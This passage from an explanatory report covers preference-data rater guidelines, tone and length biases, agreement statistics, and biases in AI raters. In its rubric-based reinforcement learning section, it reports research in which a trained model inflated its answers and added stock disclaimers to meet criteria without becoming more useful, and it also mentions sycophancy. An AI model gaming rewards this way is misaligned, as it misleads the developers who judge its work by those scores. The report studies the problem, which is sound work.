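LAION's tone rules are the most detailed among the published guidelines. LAION told volunteers who wrote replies to remain polite and respectful "even when not given the same courtesy", and to sound friendly and approachable unless the user asked for something else. It also asked volunteers who played the user to vary how polite they were, so the data should include polite replies to rude prompts.

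The instructions for ranking replies don't mention politeness, but they tell volunteers to rank replies by how well they follow the guidelines, which cover tone. Volunteers also placed each message on a scale from rude to polite, separately from its quality. A developer can use that label to check whether volunteers tended to rank polite replies above neutral ones of similar quality. The scale's description fits users better than assistants, though, because it covers the use of words like "please", which an assistant seldom needs, as well as dismissive, rude or insulting messages.

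The other guidelines don't cover tone, apart from InstructGPT's request for kindness and one rule in NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines. In that rule, Wang and colleagues told raters to mark down "unwarranted style changes" between turns of a conversation, and they gave raters a checkbox for style changes. The checkbox omits the word "unwarranted", which matters if a user who has been joking mentions that their father has died. A rater should then prefer a reply that stops joking, even though its style has changed.

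LAION makes friendliness the default but doesn't describe what it looks like. A volunteer could see it in a clear explanation that doesn't talk down to the user, or in exclamation marks and phrases like "Great question!" The latter are easier for a volunteer to spot and for a model to produce.

### How much tone sways a choice

Evidence on tone is thinner than evidence on layout, and the results appear to conflict. Zhang and colleagues examined Arena votes and found an exclamation mark in 18.5% of preferred answers and 15.8% of rejected ones, so an answer with one won about 54% of the time. Answers with an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here are five countries", won about 53% of the time.

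*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found almost no relationship between an answer's positive sentiment or politeness markers and whether raters chose it. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has 160,800 training pairs, the correlation with being chosen was 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for politeness markers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chosen answers expressed joy and love slightly more often and anger slightly less often, but the distributions for chosen and rejected answers were nearly the same.

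Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. As a correlation, the Arena result for exclamation marks is only about 0.04, because most answers contain none. It looks larger as a win rate, which is what training acts on. Under the assumptions of the earlier examples, training on a 54% preference at β = 0.1 would leave the assistant using the exclamation mark 83% of the time. If half the answers in Anthropic's data had been positive and half negative, a correlation of 0.017 would mean that positive answers won about 51% of the time, and after training 58% of the assistant's answers would be positive.

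The data also differ. Arena visitors compare models from different companies, which often have noticeably different manners. Anthropic's raters compared two replies from its own models, which probably sounded more alike, so tone gave them less basis for choosing. The measurements may also be flawed. In Oprea and Bâra's analysis, chosen and rejected texts have the same maximum length, 10,991 characters, and nearly the same average. The counts may therefore include the conversation that the two replies share, which would dilute any difference between the replies. The refusal indicator in the same analysis flagged 72–73% of both groups, which seems too high for a dataset in which many people asked for ordinary help.

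The same analysis has a stronger result for rudeness, with rejected answers more often having very high toxicity scores. Adding a toxicity score to a reward model improved how well it distinguished chosen from rejected answers, from 0.74 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the other three features the researchers added helped as much. Toxicity covers more than bad manners (one published example is a prank involving dog feces), but raters still seem to punish offensive replies more reliably than they reward courteous ones.

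Wang and colleagues checked raters' 2024 written justifications against 24 factors from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), and found friendliness in 1.4% and politeness in 0.6%. Wang's team notes that in earlier research, stylistic and sycophantic factors substantially influenced the judgements of both people and models. A warm reply can sway raters without their mentioning or even noticing it, so the low figures don't show how often tone affected their judgements.

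Reward models can also learn a strong preference about tone from data that shows almost none. In the data used to train FsfairX, exclamation marks appeared in 15.4% of preferred answers and 15.9% of rejected ones. In the test with matched pairs, FsfairX chose the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo chose it 80.5% of the time. Leaving tone out of the guidelines doesn't stop a reward model from learning a preference about it, and the direction of that preference is left to chance.

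Arena has since added two measures of tone to its controls, the number of emoji and a five-step sentiment scale. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which introduced them, observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Arena warns that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better ones. The same doubt applies to the 54% figure for exclamation marks.

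### A tone rule

> Mark down a reply that mocks, scolds or dismisses the user, even if the user was rude first. Give no credit for greetings, praise of the question, exclamation marks or emoji. If the user describes grief, fear or pain and the replies are otherwise equally good, prefer the one that acknowledges it briefly before helping. Judge the wording of a correction, not whether the user will welcome it. If the user asks for a particular tone, treat that as an instruction.

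The first two sentences follow the pattern in Anthropic's data, where offensive replies lost comparisons and polite markers didn't help. The fourth separates courtesy from agreement. A rater who thinks of politeness as making the user feel good may prefer a reply that accepts a mistaken belief, and optimization can then strengthen that preference, as Shapira and colleagues showed for sycophancy. "That's a common belief, but the date is 1912" and "You're wrong, it's 1912" make the same correction, and the rule lets a rater prefer the first, but not a reply that leaves the wrong date uncorrected.

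Raters have to decide what counts as dismissive. A one-word "No" may be what a programmer wants when asking whether a function accepts negative numbers, but cold when someone asks whether their essay is any good. What counts as dismissive also varies by language. NVIDIA's 2025 comparisons include Japanese and Korean, in which a writer has to choose a level of politeness to form an ordinary sentence. A Korean rater can't tell from a rule written with English in mind which level an assistant should use, so developers would need to settle this for each language with raters who speak it.

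The sentence on grief, fear and pain will be the hardest to apply, and existing data offer little help with it. NVIDIA's 2025 raters skipped medical prompts, and the example in the company's guidelines is a person asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. A developer who wants the assistant to respond well to such people would have to collect those comparisons separately, from raters trained to judge them.

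## Examples, rater training and agreement checks

Raters learn a rule partly from its wording and partly from worked examples, a training course, trial tasks and reviewers' corrections. If these conflict with the wording, raters may follow them instead.

### How a rule reaches a rater

For NVIDIA's first set of ratings, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), Scale AI supplied about 200 raters in the United States. Candidates did preliminary assignments, including a check of their English, and then took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. The guidelines defined every point on each scale and gave five example prompts, each with two or three answers already scored. At least two people reviewed every label, alongside automated checks. NVIDIA discarded labels that fell short of its own standards and kept 37,120 scored answers.

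The published example uses a prompt for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One answer copies the passage's first sentence and gets 0 out of 4 for helpfulness. The other two are real summaries of about 40 words each, and both get 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. Raters can learn from this example that a very short answer may fail, but not how to choose between two good answers of different lengths.

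Reviewing labels one at a time is also a weak check on length bias. A reviewer can usually find a reason for a rater's choice of the longer answer, and a habit of choosing longer answers shows only across many choices. A qualifying test can check for this habit by including, for example, ten pairs that its writers consider tied on everything except length. In the earlier invented example, raters who followed their own taste chose the longer answer in 65% of ties. Such a rater would choose the shorter answer in eight or more of the ten pairs only 0.5% of the time. A rater who knows to choose the shorter answer in a tie, and slips once in twenty pairs, would do so 99% of the time. The test also needs pairs in which the longer answer deserves to win, or raters could pass by always choosing the shorter one.

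### The photosynthesis example

The photosynthesis example in NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines, discussed earlier for its layout, also shows how a verdict can make the rule on length less clear. The answer rated "slightly better" has about 250 words, and the other has about 120. Wang and colleagues credit the longer answer for its formatting and add that it "gives additional facts about photosynthesis".

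The rule that ties go to the shorter answer doesn't apply here, because one answer was better formatted and formatting ranks above length. The verdict would have followed the rules without any mention of extra facts.

The extra facts are harder to judge, because "additional" could mean they were required, helpful or unnecessary. If the prompt called for them, the shorter answer is incomplete. Under the guidelines, an incomplete answer is less correct, and raters can't use "slightly better" when two answers differ in correctness. If the facts weren't required but made the process easier to understand, they count in favor of clarity and "slightly better" is the right label. If they were neither required nor helpful, the guidelines penalize them.

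Each answer also includes facts that the other leaves out. The longer one names the two stages of photosynthesis, says where each happens, and explains why dim light slows the process. Only the shorter one mentions that carbon dioxide and temperature can limit the rate, and that chloroplasts move within the cell. A rater who compared the facts closely might still prefer the longer answer, but would have to weigh one set against the other.

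A rater who studies the verdict is likely to learn a simpler rule, that more facts count in an answer's favor. The published example for "better" fits the same rule. It compares two unformatted paragraphs on renewable energy, and the 50-word one beats the 43-word one for its "additional information". In the example for "much better", the shorter answer wins, but only because the longer one mislabels its list and contains false claims. None of the published examples shows a shorter answer winning when the two are otherwise equally good. NVIDIA's raters also saw unpublished examples, and one of those may show this.

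The same raters scored each answer before comparing the two, and the scoring guidelines include an example in which the shorter answer scores higher. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) give a prompt that asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" scores 4 for helpfulness, and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" scores 3. Both get full marks for correctness and coherence. A rater can't tell from this whether the longer answer lost a point for its length or for ignoring the instruction to answer yes or no.

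### A corrected pair

A clearer set of examples would keep the layout the same and change only what the extra words do. In the following invented pair, the prompt is "Explain how light intensity affects photosynthesis." The shorter answer is the same both times:

> Photosynthesis speeds up as light gets stronger, then levels off, and very strong light can slow it down.

Each longer answer begins with those two sentences and adds exactly 25 words.

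| | Length earns its place | Length does not earn its place |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | It levels off when something else, often carbon dioxide, is in short supply, and it slows because excess light damages proteins that the process needs. | Photosynthesis takes place in chloroplasts, which contain a green pigment called chlorophyll. It produces the oxygen we breathe and the glucose plants use to grow. |
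| Verdict | The longer answer is better. | The shorter answer is slightly better. |
| Reason | The prompt asks for an explanation, and only the longer answer gives the causes. | Neither answer gives the causes, so they are equally complete. The added facts are true but aren't about light intensity. |

Both longer answers have 51 words, so raters can't get both verdicts right by judging length alone. The second verdict also shows that true, relevant-sounding facts can be padding, which the photosynthesis example doesn't settle.

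The guidelines would also need similar pairs for other tasks, such as code, recipes and yes-or-no questions, because raters who saw only one pair could conclude that causes always count and definitions never do.

### Examples leave a pattern in the data

Research on other kinds of data suggests that workers copy more from examples than the instruction writers intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Paid workers had written most of the questions from instructions that included examples. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples and checked for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the questions.

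Workers sometimes repeated a pattern more often than it appeared in the instruction examples. In the Quoref dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for a name in the same way, compared with about 59% of the questions workers wrote. This happened in five datasets, all of which had relatively many examples, so adding more examples of the same kind may not help.

These figures alone can't show that the examples caused the pattern, since some tasks may produce similar questions even without examples. In a small experiment, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples.

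| Task | Questions with the dominant pattern, without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| How long an event lasts | 38% | 68% |
| Who or what a text refers to | 8% | 32% |

The students also used about twice as many different patterns when they had no examples.

Raters who compare answers don't write anything that could copy an example's wording, but they could start to favor the kind of answer that wins in the examples. No experiment in this study tested that. NVIDIA's data is weak evidence against simple copying. The first answer shown wins in all three of its published examples that have a winner, but raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. However, raters may copy a preference for extra facts more readily than one for position, because extra facts seem like a good reason to choose an answer and position is obviously a bad one.

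Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool. They also advise researchers to check for patterns during data collection. For preference comparisons, a developer could record the length, layout and position of each preferred response in the examples before raters see them, then do the same for the first few hundred labels.

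### What kappa measures

To find out whether raters apply guidelines in the same way, developers have several of them judge the same answers. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but raters also agree by luck. If two raters each call 80% of answers "average length" at random, they will agree on at least 64% of answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

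Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The ordinary version treats a difference of one point on a five-point scale as seriously as a difference of four. NVIDIA used the quadratic weighted version, in which the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. It can be written as

κ = 1 − D / E

where D is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer, and E is the average squared difference if their scores were unrelated. If two raters match on half the answers and differ by one point on the rest, D is 0.5. With E at 2, kappa is 0.75.

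Wang and colleagues reported kappa for HelpSteer2 at three stages. The last column gives the standard deviation of the final scores across answers.

| Rating | First collection | After clarifications and quality control | After filtering | Spread of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |
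| Complexity of language | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |

### Why agreement on verbosity stays lower

Verbosity has a lower kappa than helpfulness partly because its scores vary less. When scores vary little, E is small, and the same disagreement produces a lower kappa. If raters use the scale alike, E is about twice the square of the spread, or 3.2 for helpfulness and 1.1 for verbosity. Working back from the final kappas gives a D of about 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.52 for verbosity, so in points, raters were at least as close on verbosity as on helpfulness. The final scores are averages over several raters, which hides some of the spread, but after a rough correction for this the two disagreements are about equal.

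With a kappa of only 0.548, nearly half of the variation in one rater's verbosity scores isn't shared by another rater, so the scores are a noisy measure for a developer who wants to use them to control length.

NVIDIA also focused much of its checking on helpfulness. Three raters scored each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. In the final step, the researchers removed about 10% of the samples because raters still differed too much on helpfulness, but removed none because of disagreement about length. Removing these samples raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but by only 0.012 for verbosity.

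Verbosity may also be harder to judge, because raters can look up a disputed fact but not the length a user expected. Clearer wording could help, but the rise from 0.342 to 0.536 doesn't by itself show that it did, because NVIDIA changed several things at that stage. It clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, though the two clarifications it describes concern coherence in conversations and helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, not length. Scale AI also reviewed labels and removed raters whom it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others, and the researchers kept only the three most similar sets of scores for each sample.

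A developer could isolate the effect of wording by giving the new text to a random half of an existing group of raters, having both halves score the same answers, and calculating kappa before removing any labels.

Filtering can raise kappa even if the raters have learned nothing. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for their raw 2024 comparisons. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with a large remaining spread, and to 0.878 after they also dropped pairs with no overall preference. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, and keeping only those three would give perfect agreement. NVIDIA's raters weren't choosing at random, and most pairs had fewer than five raters, but the filtered kappa still describes the remaining labels better than it describes how raters read the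 guidelines.

High agreement doesn't make a rule good. Raters who all followed the instruction "always choose the longer answer" would have a kappa of 1.

### Disagreements over taste

Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake, or because they want different things from an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) investigates which is more common, using the unfiltered labels from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters for each pair. The raters' kappa was only 0.389 on HelpSteer2 and 0.268 on MultiPref. Excluding pairs that every rater judged a tie or only slightly different, raters disagreed about the winner in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs.

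The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the apparent causes, often more than one for each pair. Verbosity was the most common, contributing to 44% of the disputes in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. Format contributed to 32% and 20%, and errors in the answers to 24% and 14%. In one MultiPref pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift. One answer takes 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other takes 53 words to say that it depends on the person's taste.

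The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters. When three of them classified the same disputes separately, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they often disagreed about the causes too. Still, the results cast doubt on treating every minority vote as noise. They also complicate the idea that raters in general like long answers, because a modest average preference for length can average out one group that likes detail and another that dislikes it.

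A reward model that gives each answer one score doesn't preserve disagreement between raters well. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer on disputed pairs about as strongly as on pairs where raters agreed, even when they trained the models on every rater's vote instead of the majority's.

A developer can respond by writing a more specific rule. For the necklace question, the developer might tell raters to expect a short recommendation with one or two reasons, which would probably raise agreement. But the people who wanted the 356-word answer would still want it, and the labels would now record the developer's decision about length instead of the raters' differing tastes. That may be reasonable for a single assistant that needs a default, but without the unfiltered labels, the developer wouldn't know how many users the default is likely to disappoint.

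### One scale, two companies

Raters can agree on which answer is better but differ in how strong a preference they report. HelpSteer3's raters from Scale AI gave firmer judgements than those from Translated, and Wang and colleagues suggest that either the companies' training or the difficulty of the prompts could explain this. Comparing all the groups with the 2024 data complicates both explanations. ShareGPT and WildChat are collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, and WildChat's are more recent.

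| Comparisons | Company | Main source of prompts | Where the overall preferences clustered | Spread of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near zero | 1.72 |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | "better", in both directions | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | "better", in both directions | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, programming | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "better", in both directions | 1.92 |
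| HelpSteer3, other languages | Translated | ShareGPT | near zero | 1.70 |

Scale AI's raters gave preferences that clustered near zero in 2024 and around "better" in 2025, so the choice of company can't fully explain the difference. The source of the prompts can't either, because the programming prompts came from ShareGPT and still drew firm judgements. Programming questions may be harder than other ShareGPT prompts, and Scale AI may have changed its training between the projects. The 2025 guidelines also tied the strength of a preference to the difference in helpfulness scores. An overall preference near zero can mean either that raters saw little difference or that they disagreed and their scores canceled out.

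The difference matters if a developer weights pairs by preference strength, as NVIDIA did in 2024. A company that trains its raters to sound sure would then give those raters' tastes in length and layout more influence over the reward model. Sending the same few hundred pairs and the same guidelines to both companies would show how much of the gap comes from the raters.

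## Giving the same wording to AI raters

If a developer rewrites a rule and sends the same pairs back to the same people, the result is hard to interpret because those people have already judged the pairs and practiced the old rule. Trying each version on a random half of the raters, as suggested earlier, costs more, and the two halves may differ in taste. AI raters, which are language models that compare or score answers from written instructions, avoid both problems. They keep no memory between requests, so the same model can judge the same pairs under the old wording and the new.

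It is also cheap. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports that the setup that agreed best with people cost about $0.001 per comparison, so judging 400 pairs again would cost about 40 cents.

The comparison needs care because AI raters can respond to parts of a prompt that nobody meant as instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) generated two similar answers to each of 80 questions and had three models compare them in both orders. Under the default prompt, Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. Changing only the assistants' names in the prompt lowered this to 11.2%, while GPT-4's rate changed little, from 30.0% to 28.7%. Adding a rule about length also makes the prompt longer and moves the text around it, so a careful test includes a third version of the prompt with an irrelevant sentence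 in the same place.

### An early instruction to ignore length

The 80 questions belong to MT-Bench, a benchmark in which AI raters compare chat assistants. Its default prompt for comparisons tells the rater not to let answer length influence its verdict.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether AI raters reward padding. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A rater failed if it called the padded answer better.

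| AI rater | Failures out of 23 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 8.7% |

All three models called two identical answers a tie, so the failures came from the padding. The main text doesn't state which prompt the raters had for this test. If it was the default one, two of the three models were swayed by padding despite an explicit instruction, and GPT-4 might have resisted the padding without that instruction. Either way, the test used only one version of the prompt, so it can't show what effect the instruction had.

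GPT-4's verdicts also agreed with those of expert human raters 85% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 81% between two humans. This doesn't rule out a length bias, because GPT-4 and the human raters could share one.

AI raters have since improved on MT-Bench. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 of them and reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. The audit used its own protocol, so its figures may not be on the same scale as Soumik's, which show a clear preference for padding in several models.

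### Corrections that don't mention length

Soumik compared nine ways of running an AI rater, including a plain prompt as the baseline.

| Strategy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Asks for a verdict and a reason |
| Position swap | Asks twice with the order reversed, and records a tie if the verdicts differ |
| Repeated asking | Asks the same model three times with different randomness and takes the majority |
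| Mixed panel | Combines models from different companies |
| Rubric | Has the rater score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 |
| Step-by-step | Requires a written analysis before the verdict |
| Reference answer | Guides the rater with a reference answer |
| Full combination | Combines several of the other strategies |
| Budget combination | Merges the rubric and the step-by-step analysis, then asks twice with the order reversed |

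As Soumik describes them, none of the nine includes instructions on how to treat length. The rubric comes closest, but its criteria include completeness and depth, which extra text can appear to add, and it has no separate score for concision.

Soumik tested length in two ways. One, the padding test, uses 50 pairs in which a model expanded a short answer without adding facts, so Soumik counts a tie as the right verdict. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The score is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. A score of +1 means the rater always chose the longer answer, and 0 means it favored neither.

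The truncation test has 25 pairs in which the longer answer should win. Soumik cut thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length and counted how often raters preferred the complete version. The table gives the results for the three strategies with published figures on both tests.

| AI rater | Padding score, plain prompt | Step-by-step | Budget combination | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt | Step-by-step | Budget combination |
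|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Under the plain prompt, three models leaned towards the padded answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter answer. All five usually recognized when the longer answer was more complete. Neither of the more elaborate strategies reduced the preference for length across the models. The average padding score rose from +0.18 to +0.30 with step-by-step analysis and to +0.33 with the budget combination. With only 50 pairs, a single score could be off by almost 0.3 by chance, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than any one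 change.

Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts may lead raters to see the longer answer as more thorough. Or the prompts may have made raters more decisive, so that an existing leaning showed more often. On MT-Bench, Claude called 24% of pairs ties with the plain prompt and 4% after step-by-step analysis. But GPT-4o called more ties after step-by-step analysis, and its padding score still rose.

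The same strategies often improved agreement with people. The budget combination raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. A developer who chose a prompt by that measure would have picked the combination, even though both models showed more bias towards padding with it. The human judges may also have preferred longer answers, or the prompts may have improved the raters' judgement of accuracy and relevance enough to outweigh the extra bias towards length.

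Step-by-step analysis had the opposite effect on formatting. In Soumik's comparisons of the same content in markdown and in plain prose, it lowered Gemini Pro's score for preferring markdown from +0.76 to +0.60, and Claude's from +0.68 to +0.49. Soumik recommends either removing formatting differences before judging or telling AI raters to disregard them, but didn't test that instruction.

A tie is also only one possible right answer to the padding test. Under NVIDIA's rule that ties go to the shorter answer, a perfect rater would score −1. None of the five raters scored near −1, but they had not been told to follow that rule.

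### Length and the amount of information

"Ignore length" is ambiguous, because a longer answer usually contains more information. It could mean ignoring the number of words or ignoring the extra information too. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They assume that a rater's view of an answer's quality combines two parts:

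quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers features such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict given the question. Information mass tends to rise with length, but repeating a paragraph doesn't increase it.

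GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. To vary desirability, the researchers had it write answers that were biased, illogical, inconsistent, offensive or full of broad, unrelated details, while keeping information mass about the same. All of these usually lost to the ordinary answers, as did an answer repeated three times, despite its extra length. To vary information mass, the researchers asked for concise or detailed answers without giving instructions about the other qualities. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

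On this account, GPT-4 favored longer answers mainly for what the added words contained. Some older results don't fit. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 chose lists that only repeated themselves in other words, perhaps because the models did not detect the repetition. Soumik's expanded answers are a less certain exception, since text that elaborates without new facts may still be hard to predict.

The measure also leaves out whether the user wanted the information, and an unexpected digression can have high entropy. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues told models to write answers that were "richly detailed", relevant and logical. On one benchmark, this raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. The prompt gave GPT-4 no new knowledge, so a rater that counts detail in an answer's favor can reward a model just for writing more of what it already knows. Some of those wins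 may have been deserved, because an ordinary answer can leave out something useful.

Telling such a rater to ignore word count would probably change little, because it wasn't rewarding word count. The instruction has to say whether true, relevant information that nobody asked for should count. NVIDIA's photosynthesis example leaves this unclear for human raters too.

### Lists of what an answer must contain

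Developers increasingly give AI raters a list of criteria for each prompt. The rater marks each criterion as met or not, and the assistant trains on the total:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, which used one fixed set of principles for every task. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions, with criteria from the public collection RubricHub.

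The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the rater has to check. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how often the model met those criteria before and after training with a strong AI rater.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or topics are present | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
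| A safety disclaimer is present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| The answer contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something else is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The first three types of criteria ask for something to be present and together carry 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for faults carry 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to meet more of the criteria that ask for something to be present (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to meeting the criteria that check for faults.

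The imbalance would matter even if the AI rater made no mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, nine that ask for content and one that forbids padding. A short answer that meets five content criteria and has no padding scores 6 out of 10, while a long, padded answer that meets seven scores 7. The short answer would win only if the padding criterion had more than twice the weight of each of the others. Most criteria are easier to write as things to include, since the author can list facts from a good answer but can't foresee every way an answer could be tedious.

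Mahmoud and colleagues then gave the same pairs of medical answers, one from before training and one from after, to the same three AI raters (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) under two sets of instructions, which is hard to do with human raters. With the criteria, the raters preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. With instructions that left out the criteria and asked for scores from 1 to 7 on several qualities, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%.

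| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the model met disclaimer criteria more than twice as often, but its safety score fell slightly. One would expect this if the model had learned to add stock warnings instead of useful ones.

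The second set of instructions, however, favored concise answers. It made conciseness one of five qualities to score and told raters to rank a shorter, fully accurate response above one that listed many items with several mistakes. This wording may explain part of the reversal. That would support the point that instructions can decide whether the longer answer wins, and weaken the claim that the trained model's answers were simply worse.

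Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational, so the study doesn't prove that the criteria caused the extra length. They name changing the weights as a natural next experiment. The medical answers also grew more when a weaker model judged them during training, becoming 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.8 times under the stronger model.

Some of the raters' mistakes also depended on how the criteria were written. The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the AI rater used in training judged that an answer met a criterion and all three stronger models disagreed. In 32.9% of them, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. Rules about length often combine two requirements. For example, LAION's penalty for superfluous details applies only if two conditions hold, so an AI rater that tends to check only one would apply it too often.

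### Wording that could be tested

These results suggest that instructions should describe the extra material instead of mentioning length, and should let the shorter answer win. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) does the first by asking raters to score "necessity" from 1 to 7, alongside coverage and correctness. The top score means that removing any part would noticeably weaken the answer. Answers lose points for restatement, boilerplate, pleasantries, and any section, example or caveat included only to sound thorough. There is no separate scale for answers that are too short, so that has to be reflected in the coverage score.

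The necessity scale suits the scoring of single answers. The following draft is for comparisons:

> List what the longer answer contains that the shorter one lacks. Cross out anything that repeats an earlier point, doesn't bear on the question, or would fit under any answer on the same topic. If nothing is left, choose the shorter answer, unless it is less accurate. If something is left, check that it is true and decide whether this user would miss it.

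Each sentence about crossing out has one condition, because raters in Mahmoud and colleagues' study often checked only part of a compound condition. The draft also directs the raters' analysis to the extra material. Soumik's request for step-by-step analysis was general, and raters who analyzed answers that way did not favor padding any less.

Running Soumik's 75 length pairs under four wordings would cost about 30 cents at the price quoted earlier. The wordings could be a plain prompt, the same prompt with an irrelevant sentence added, an instruction to ignore length, and the draft above. Both tests are necessary, just as a qualifying test for people needs pairs in which the longer answer is better.

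| How the rater responds to the new wording | Padding score | Chooses the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | unchanged | unchanged |
| Stops rewarding padding, and calls equal answers ties | 0 | nearly always |
| Gives ties to the shorter answer | −1 | nearly always |
| Prefers brevity everywhere | −1 | almost never |

Soumik's truncated answers lack more than half of the original text, so they are too easy a test to reveal a milder overcorrection. A harder set would remove only one necessary sentence from each answer. Some of the removed sentences should be hedges, because Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalizing length discourages hedging, and an instruction to cut words could do the same.

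### What carries over to people

If nearly all the credit is for things that an answer includes, human raters who follow the instructions carefully will reward longer answers, just as AI raters will. "Ignore length" is also ambiguous for both, so an AI rater can be a cheap first test of draft guidelines. If two careful models interpret a rule in opposite ways, people may too.

The same instruction can affect people and AI raters by different amounts, and perhaps in different directions. Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs that differed only in formatting. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI raters chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the people at 53%. Two people are too few to estimate human taste precisely, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. But an instruction strong enough to bring Gemini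 Pro down from 97% to 50% might push people well below 50% and make them reject tables that help.

Human raters also get tired. A long answer takes them more time to read, so they could skim it, resent it or give it credit for looking thorough. An AI rater doesn't get more tired as a batch goes on, so it can't show whether a rule still works late in a person's shift. It also can't show whether a training course for human raters worked.

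If a hundred people misread a rule in different ways, some of their errors cancel out, but one AI rater judging every pair can repeat the same misreading in all of them. The reward model then learns that misreading as a consistent preference. Using several models helps only if they don't share the bias, and in Soumik's results, three models leaned the same way on padding.

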